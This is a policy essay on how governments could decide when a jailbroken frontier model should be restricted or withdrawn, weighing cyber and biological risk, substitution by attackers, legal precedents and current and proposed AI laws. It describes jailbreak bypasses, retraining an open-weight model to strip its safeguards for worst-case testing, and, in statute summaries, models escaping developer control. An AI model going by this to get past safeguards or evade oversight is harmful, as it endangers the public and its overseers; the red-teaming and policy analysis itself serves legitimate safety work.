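One reason to expect a jailbreak to cause real harm sooner in hacking than in biology is that a model can perform most of the hacking steps itself, and a failed step often delays the attack by only a few minutes. Biological work still requires a person to obtain materials, grow cells and notice when something has gone wrong, and a failed step can set the work back by weeks. Even perfect instructions from a model would help only with the steps where the person lacked good instructions.

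Software companies can also repair a flaw much faster than governments can protect a population from a new disease. Even a vaccine developed in record time reaches most people only after many have been infected. But many system owners take months to install a patch, and Google's threat intelligence specialists told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that attackers could exploit slow patching and overworked security teams, and might have the initiative in the short term.

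Defenders also gain more from AI help with hacking than with biology. Software owners can use the same skills as attackers to find a flaw, then fix it permanently. A vaccine developer may learn something useful from a model's explanation of how to make a virus more dangerous, but that knowledge doesn't remove the danger the way a software fix does. Blocking help with hacking therefore takes more away from defenders than blocking the most dangerous biological questions, as long as the biological block is narrow enough to allow ordinary medical research.

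Biological risk could still be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to start a pandemic, each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and a pandemic would kill 10 million people. If a jailbroken model makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 4,000 expected deaths a year, even though there would almost certainly be no pandemic in any given year and no trial of 153 people could detect the change. If only ten people a year try, it adds 40. A regulator can't wait for a record of successful attacks to find out which estimate is closer to the truth.

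So a regulator has reason to be stricter about a serious biological gap. The case for weighing average harm against the benefits is stronger for hacking, because attacks are common and defenders need the same abilities. The exception is a bypass that allows attacks on power grids, hospitals or other systems whose failure would kill people before anyone could install a patch.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

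OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 was irreversible. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, so a test with the safeguards in place would have given little information about the danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI's researchers instead acted as a well-resourced attacker and retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

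They then compared the result with existing models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

In the study, OpenAI assumed the worst about the safeguards and the attacker's skill, then asked how much harm the release would add. People usually treat these two ways of reasoning as alternatives. The comparison with o3 showed whether gpt-oss crossed a fixed threshold, regardless of what competitors were doing. The comparison with open-weight models showed what attackers would gain from gpt-oss that they couldn't already download. A regulator who used only the second comparison would face the problem of standards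 that fall with each release.

The method has limits. OpenAI tested its own product and decided for itself what counted as dangerous, although outside experts reviewed its approach. Its "worst case" was the most its researchers could get out of the model in summer 2025, but attackers can keep improving a downloaded model for years with better data and software.

Since then, Chinese developers have released much stronger open-weight models, so withdrawing gpt-oss today would achieve little even if it were possible. One of these newer models, Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5. In November 2026, ABC News carried a report that, according to the FBI, attackers had used an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins. This shows that attackers are building automated systems around AI, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models are causing the damage, because an open-source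 tool may run on a closed model.

A regulator could use the same method for closed models, and more easily, because the developer can switch the safeguards off. In June officials already had a suitable model to test, since Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Comparing Mythos 5 with other public models would have shown the most that any hacking bypass of Fable 5 could add.

### When a blocked attacker switches models

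The critics' point that a blocked attacker can move to another model is a serious objection, particularly when some leading models cost so much less to jailbreak than others. How much blocking achieves depends on how much worse the attacker does with the replacement:

> Harm prevented = number of attackers × (harm with the blocked model − harm with the next best option)

Suppose ten groups would each do 100 units of harm a month with the strongest model, and blocking that model would deprive honest users of 300 units of benefit a month.

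| Harm per group with the next best model | Harm prevented by blocking | Net benefit of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | −250 |
| 70 | 300 | 0 |
| 40 | 600 | 300 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 |

In this example, the substitution argument works only if the next best model is more than 70% as useful for causing harm. This threshold rises with the potential harm. If each group could do 10,000 units of harm, blocking would be worthwhile until the replacement was 99.7% as useful. So "they could use another model" is a good reply for a minor gap, but for a catastrophic gap it works only if the other model is practically as good.

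Some attackers will also give up instead of switching. If one in five does, blocking in the first row prevents 240 units instead of 50. That still doesn't justify blocking in this example, but it would if the loss to honest users were 200. Amateurs are probably more likely to give up than intelligence services are.

Benchmark scores can understate the difference between two models. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, or 73% as many. But Mythos sometimes finished the attack and Opus 4.6 never did. If an attacker gains only by finishing, Opus 4.6 is useless as a replacement, and blocking Mythos prevents all of the harm. If an attacker can profit from getting partway in, for example by stealing some files, 73% may be a better estimate of how useful the replacement is. The regulator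 has to compare the harm attackers could cause with each model, which requires tests on whole attacks.

A large gap also closes with time. CMS noted fears that open-weight models could match Mythos Preview within six months, in which case blocking the stronger model would delay attackers by only about that long. In hacking, some of the benefit lasts after attackers catch up, because defenders can fix flaws in the meantime. A block that also took the model away from defenders would lose much of that benefit. In biology, a delay mostly postpones the risk, unless governments use the time to improve defenses such as disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders.

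The substitution argument gets stronger each time a better open-weight model appears, yet the White House's voluntary testing skips these models, according to the title of PYMNTS's article. A witness at a House hearing called for capable American open-weight models as "a real alternative" to foreign ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Such models would help defenders who don't want to depend on Chinese ones, but each release would also give blocked attackers a more capable fallback.

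## What the law has required for dangers that cannot be removed

Regulators of food, chemicals and nuclear power had to decide how much danger to tolerate long before language models existed. In the United States, some began with a strict worst-case rule and later relaxed it. But most of the hazards they dealt with could not act deliberately, which limits what an AI regulator can borrow.

### Describing the worst case

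The National Environmental Policy Act makes US agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations for these studies. If an agency could not get important facts because they cost too much to obtain or were beyond existing science, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and say how likely that case was.

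Courts applied this duty to remote events. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in Galveston Bay.

The council replaced the rule in 1986 after concluding that it led to endless speculation, since someone can always imagine a worse case. The new rule still required agencies to cover unlikely catastrophes, but only where the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "pure conjecture".

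The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State. State officials feared that development around the resort could cut a herd of mule deer by more than half, and an appeals court had ordered the Forest Service to prepare a worst case analysis. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that the Act had never required such an analysis and that the council had good reason to stop "overemphasizing highly speculative harms". They also held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". So even under the 1978 rule, an agency could describe a disaster in full and then approve the project.

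The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, but the 1986 test is still sensible for jailbreaks. A bypass that testers have reproduced is credible evidence, while a guess about what it might lead to is closer to conjecture until someone tries to extend the bypass.

The comparison fails because the chance of an attack depends partly on whether anyone has prepared for it. A remote accident stays remote even if the agency leaves it out of its impact statement, but an attacker can look for the scenario that a developer ignored. A published worst-case analysis might even show attackers where to start.

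### The ban on additives that cause cancer

The Delaney clause, part of a 1958 law on food additives, is the closest American precedent for a rule that any exploitable gap should block a model. Under the clause, no additive is considered safe at any dose if it is found to "induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

The rule became more burdensome as chemists learned to detect smaller traces and laboratories tested more substances on animals. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk from a dye called Orange No. 17 at no more than one in 19 billion. If everyone alive at the time had used the dye all their lives, the expected number of cancer cases would have been at most about a quarter of one. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals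 court accepted that the risk was trivial but struck down the dye's approval because Congress had allowed no exceptions.

Congress and the FDA softened the ban in stages. From 1962, farmers could give animals a cancer-causing drug if inspectors found no residue in the meat. In 1977 Congress stopped the FDA from banning the sweetener saccharin. The FDA later decided to apply the clause to an additive as a whole rather than to each impurity in it. The largest change was the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure.

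*Regulating Pesticides in Food*, a 1987 study by the National Research Council, explained that the clause kept out new pesticides with tiny cancer risks, while older and more dangerous ones stayed on the market because regulators had approved them under earlier rules. A ban on models with any jailbreak could have the same effect if officials applied it only to new releases. Fable 5 would be offline, and people would go on using models that FAR.AI could jailbreak for under $300.

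The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 because the dye caused cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

Better testing will find more bypasses, just as better chemistry found more traces of harmful substances. A rule that ignored the severity of bypasses could therefore block more models each year even as safeguards improved. But an AI regulator can ignore a trivial outcome more safely than a rare one. A bypass that almost nobody can find may work for thousands of people once its finder publishes it, whereas an online description does not make a dye that harms one person in 19 billion any more dangerous.

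### The benzene decision

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount it allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no exposure was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve.

The Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Four justices wrote in the main opinion that "safe" is "not the equivalent of 'risk-free'". OSHA first had to prove that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit.

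The opinion gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from inhaling petrol vapour is. The second risk is a million times the first, and the justices left OSHA to judge the risks in between. The agency did not need certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thinking supported them.

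In 1987 OSHA again adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates of the risk. Meeting the demand for evidence had taken seven years, during which employers could legally expose workers to ten times that level. An AI regulator that had to wait that long would be ruling on models that were no longer in use.

OSHA could study people who had worked with benzene. Nobody has comparable records of the foreign agencies that might misuse a model, and those agencies can change their methods once defenders notice a pattern. If a court demanded a figure like "one in a thousand" from an AI regulator, the regulator would need to know the number of attackers, which Murray and colleagues' experts could not agree on. A more practical standard would require significant evidence of what a bypass lets an attacker do and how much work it takes, since testers can measure both.

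### Nuclear accidents and nuclear attackers

American nuclear rules combine fixed scenarios with probabilities. A plant must withstand a set of "design-basis accidents", including the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. If that pipe breaks, the emergency cooling must keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F. The operator can't avoid this requirement by arguing that such a break is unlikely.

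The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has goals for overall risk. Since 1986 it has aimed for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Its staff use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors exactly met that benchmark, a core would be damaged about once every 106 years.

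By estimating probabilities, a 1975 government study of reactor safety found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the dramatic pipe break did. The fixed list had obscured this. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. A regulator who concentrates on the most frightening jailbreak could likewise neglect a more ordinary one.

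Neither method is meant to eliminate all risk. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), an appeals court held that the "adequate protection" required by law almost certainly does not mean zero risk. The rules may also change soon. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal that could be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

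Failure probabilities are useful for pipes because pipes break by chance. If a plant has three pipes, each with a 1% chance of breaking in a year, replacing one with an unbreakable pipe cuts the expected number of breaks by a third. But if an attacker knows three ways to bypass an AI model's safeguards, closing one barely hinders them, because they can use either of the other two.

For sabotage, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers that a nuclear plant's guards must be able to defeat, instead of estimating the chance of an attack. This "design-basis threat" is a group of well-trained, armed people who may have explosives, a vehicle bomb, help from an insider or the ability to attack computers. The NRC keeps the exact numbers and weapons secret. At least every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's guards.

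The regulations also do not require a nuclear plant's owner to defend it against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". In June, US officials feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services would exploit Fable 5. A nuclear operator could leave that kind of threat to the government.

This is the best model for AI among the older rules. A regulator could require safeguards to withstand, say, five experts with $1 million and six weeks, so a developer would know before launch what standard it had to meet. The government would take responsibility for stronger attackers, but protecting a chatbot has no obvious equivalent to posting soldiers around a power station. A jailbreaker can also make thousands of attempts from a distance, unlike someone physically attacking a plant. The regulator would have to specify a more capable attacker as tools for finding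 jailbreaks improved.

### Europe's Code of Practice

An AI rule's strictness depends on which attacker it assumes, how much risk it allows, who must prove that a model is within that limit, and what the regulator can do if it isn't. Among current laws, the European Union's covers these points most completely.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.

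The chapter tells developers to test a model with the abilities that people who might misuse it would realistically have, and to make safeguards robust against jailbreaks. It sets no budget, team size or number of hours for these tests. A developer that assumes the attacker is a lone amateur will get a very different result from one that assumes a military unit, although each has to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

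Developers also choose how much risk is acceptable. They define tiers of risk, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section called "systemic risk acceptance determination", with tiers for the same four dangers. Companies were already doing something similar in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies of 12 companies set thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and need new protections.

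METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also wrote a sample policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on the chapter. METR warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A developer could presumably satisfy much of the Code on paper and still have weak safeguards.

The burden of proof is on the developer, who has to report its reasoning to the AI Office around the time of release. The developer normally also needs independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. If a new bypass seriously undermines the developer's reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the developer has to revise its assessment. The Code lists restricting or withdrawing the model among the possible responses.

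The European Commission can go further, under powers that the Act gives it from 2 August 2026. It can demand new safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The condition for these measures is worded more loosely than the one for new safeguards, even though the measures are harsher. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for new safeguards.

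The Act's definition of systemic risk makes a recall over a minor bypass difficult, because the risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. If small, older models can write the same exploit demonstration, as Anthropic found, the danger hardly meets that test. Officials would have to show that the technique could also unlock abilities specific to the most advanced models.

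### California and New York

Both states considered banning the release of dangerous models, then settled for making developers more open about them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes as an earlier attempt to regulate the largest models. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

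SB 53, its successor, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety policy and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that before a release they must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation but can't order a model offline.

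SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but doesn't specify an attacker. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

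That last condition leaves out much of what people feared in June. A criminal who uses a jailbreak to get exploit code and then runs the attack personally is supervising it. The law's list of critical safety incidents doesn't include jailbreaks either, so a developer doesn't have to report one unless it leads to a listed incident.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law doesn't cover damage that adds up across many smaller ones. If 1,000 criminals share a bypass and each does $2 million of damage to a different company, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The law is about rare disasters and is of little use to a regulator worried about ordinary misuse.

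SB 53 handles comparisons with other tools well, though. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook in its defense but not a rival's chatbot, so two companies with the same gap cannot each use the other's model as an excuse.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments, enacted in March 2026, removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the two states' definitions together, including a threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. The New York Act gives developers 72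 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under both laws, developers decide how much risk to accept and describe how they manage it. A developer that promised in its policy to withdraw any model with a universal jailbreak could be fined for breaking that promise, while a competitor that had promised nothing could leave its model online. This gives developers a reason to promise less, even if the duty to publish embarrasses some of them into doing more.

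Both laws also set numerical thresholds for how severe an outcome must be, but not for how likely it must be. The NRC has a likelihood figure of one in 10,000 reactor-years, and the benzene opinion at least gave two reference points. Without similar numbers, a developer and a regulator can agree that a bypass might kill 50 people and still disagree about whether the risk is "material".

### The June order and the accord that followed

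*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the title of the early June 2026 executive order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asked developers to give the government early access to new models but set no acceptable level of risk for them. Compliance was voluntary, so developers did not have to prove anything before a launch, and the order gave officials no power to withdraw a model afterwards.

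*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finished a testing framework in August but had still not released it in September. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the government's process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many details are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, as the nuclear rules show. But the NRC publishes the kinds of attacker a plant has to stop and keeps only the details secret, so outsiders can at least argue about whether the standard is too weak.

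The White House has since made a separate accord with the leading developers. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that officials and company leaders agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, and quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors would help with the question of proof, because developers would no longer be the only judges of their own safeguards, but they still need a standard to audit against.

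Developers may have less choice in practice than "voluntary" suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. After June, a developer has good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

Britain is in a similar position, with a respected testing body that has little legal power. In November the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in regulation. The missing elements include a definition of acceptable risk, legal powers to get access to models, and a "power to stop". The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

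### The proposals in Congress

None of the bills that would give the US government clearer power to block models had become law by early December 2026. The three that had attracted the most attention would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that an Under Secretary of Commerce would license independent organisations to check developers' work and set minimum requirements for their safety policies. Like California's law, the July bill did not count a jailbreak by itself as a critical safety incident. The commentary *Congress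 moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's emergency powers applied only to catastrophic risk, for which the threshold for harm to people was 50 or more deaths or serious injuries.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards, although it would let the government block dangerous models. That combination is a little awkward because developers could largely choose their own assumptions about attackers, but would then depend on officials to agree that their models were safe enough.

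Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. The burden of proof would be on the developer. An official who had doubts about a bypass could withhold approval and wait for better evidence, without first having to show that anyone was in danger.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, who released its text on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, so officials would decide which attacker to assume and how much risk to accept. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended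 actions their models took against third parties.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. For over a year, officials could stop a model in an emergency without the standards and evaluators meant to inform such decisions. They would need at least a temporary test of severity, or the first case under the new law could look a lot like the one in June.

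Requiring danger to be immediate also works poorly for biological weapons. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, attackers needed three months to turn answers from a jailbroken model into serious harm. A regulator who waited until the danger was immediate would waste most of the time available to stop them.

This problem is worse in Anthropic's own proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the terms of a confidential draft that leaked in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay the independent evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

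Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. That seems right if the new threshold replaced broader powers like the one officials used in June. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but its draft would allow this only in a narrow set of cases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

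In November, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's main concern is how fast AI develops. A power over training could stop a company from creating a dangerous capability, but it would be little use against a bypass that someone finds three days after launch.

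*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from the same month, borrows most directly from the older rules. Under its plan, federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have its own required safeguards. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the risk, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do.

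A public scale would answer the complaint that Anthropic could not have known in advance what standard Fable 5 had to meet. But a laboratory's biosafety level depends on the germ it handles, while what an AI model does can also depend on how a user words a request. An AI scale would therefore need a level for the model without its safeguards and a separate test of how well the safeguards hold. The paper proposes penalties for companies that hide serious risks in military AI, but no power to take a model off the market.

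### Which rules could have taken Fable 5 offline

The last column of the table is a judgement about how each rule would apply to Amazon's finding if Anthropic and Katie Moussouris described it correctly. They said it was a narrow bypass that exposed known or planted flaws and gave an attacker nothing new.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a released model | Enough to withdraw Fable 5? |
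|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Very unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Fines | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Fines | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | None | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Not law | Blocking dangerous models | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Licensing | Possibly |
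| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Emergency halt | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Blocking above a high threshold | No |
| Amodei's outline | Essay | Blocks risky training instead | No |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Policy paper | None proposed | No |

MONITOR is the most likely exception because a licensing body can reject an application on weaker evidence than it needs for an emergency order. MONITOR is therefore better suited to delaying a launch than to withdrawing a model people already use. One narrow gap would still justify a refusal only if the licensing standard treated it as grounds for one.

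The answers change if an equally narrow bypass reliably gives people help with a nerve agent. The European Commission could then seek a recall, and all three bills in Congress would probably let officials block the model. California could still only impose fines. American law therefore has the opposite weakness from the one Anthropic complained about, because apart from the export rules, none of the current measures in the table would let a US regulator withdraw a model, even over a catastrophic gap.

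This helps explain why officials turned to export controls in June. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports on another attempt to close this legal gap, a July House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A new law would not by itself stop officials from using export controls again, because that power comes from a different statute. Unless Congress made the new procedure the only way to withdraw a model over weak safeguards, an administration could avoid the severity test by sending another export-control letter.
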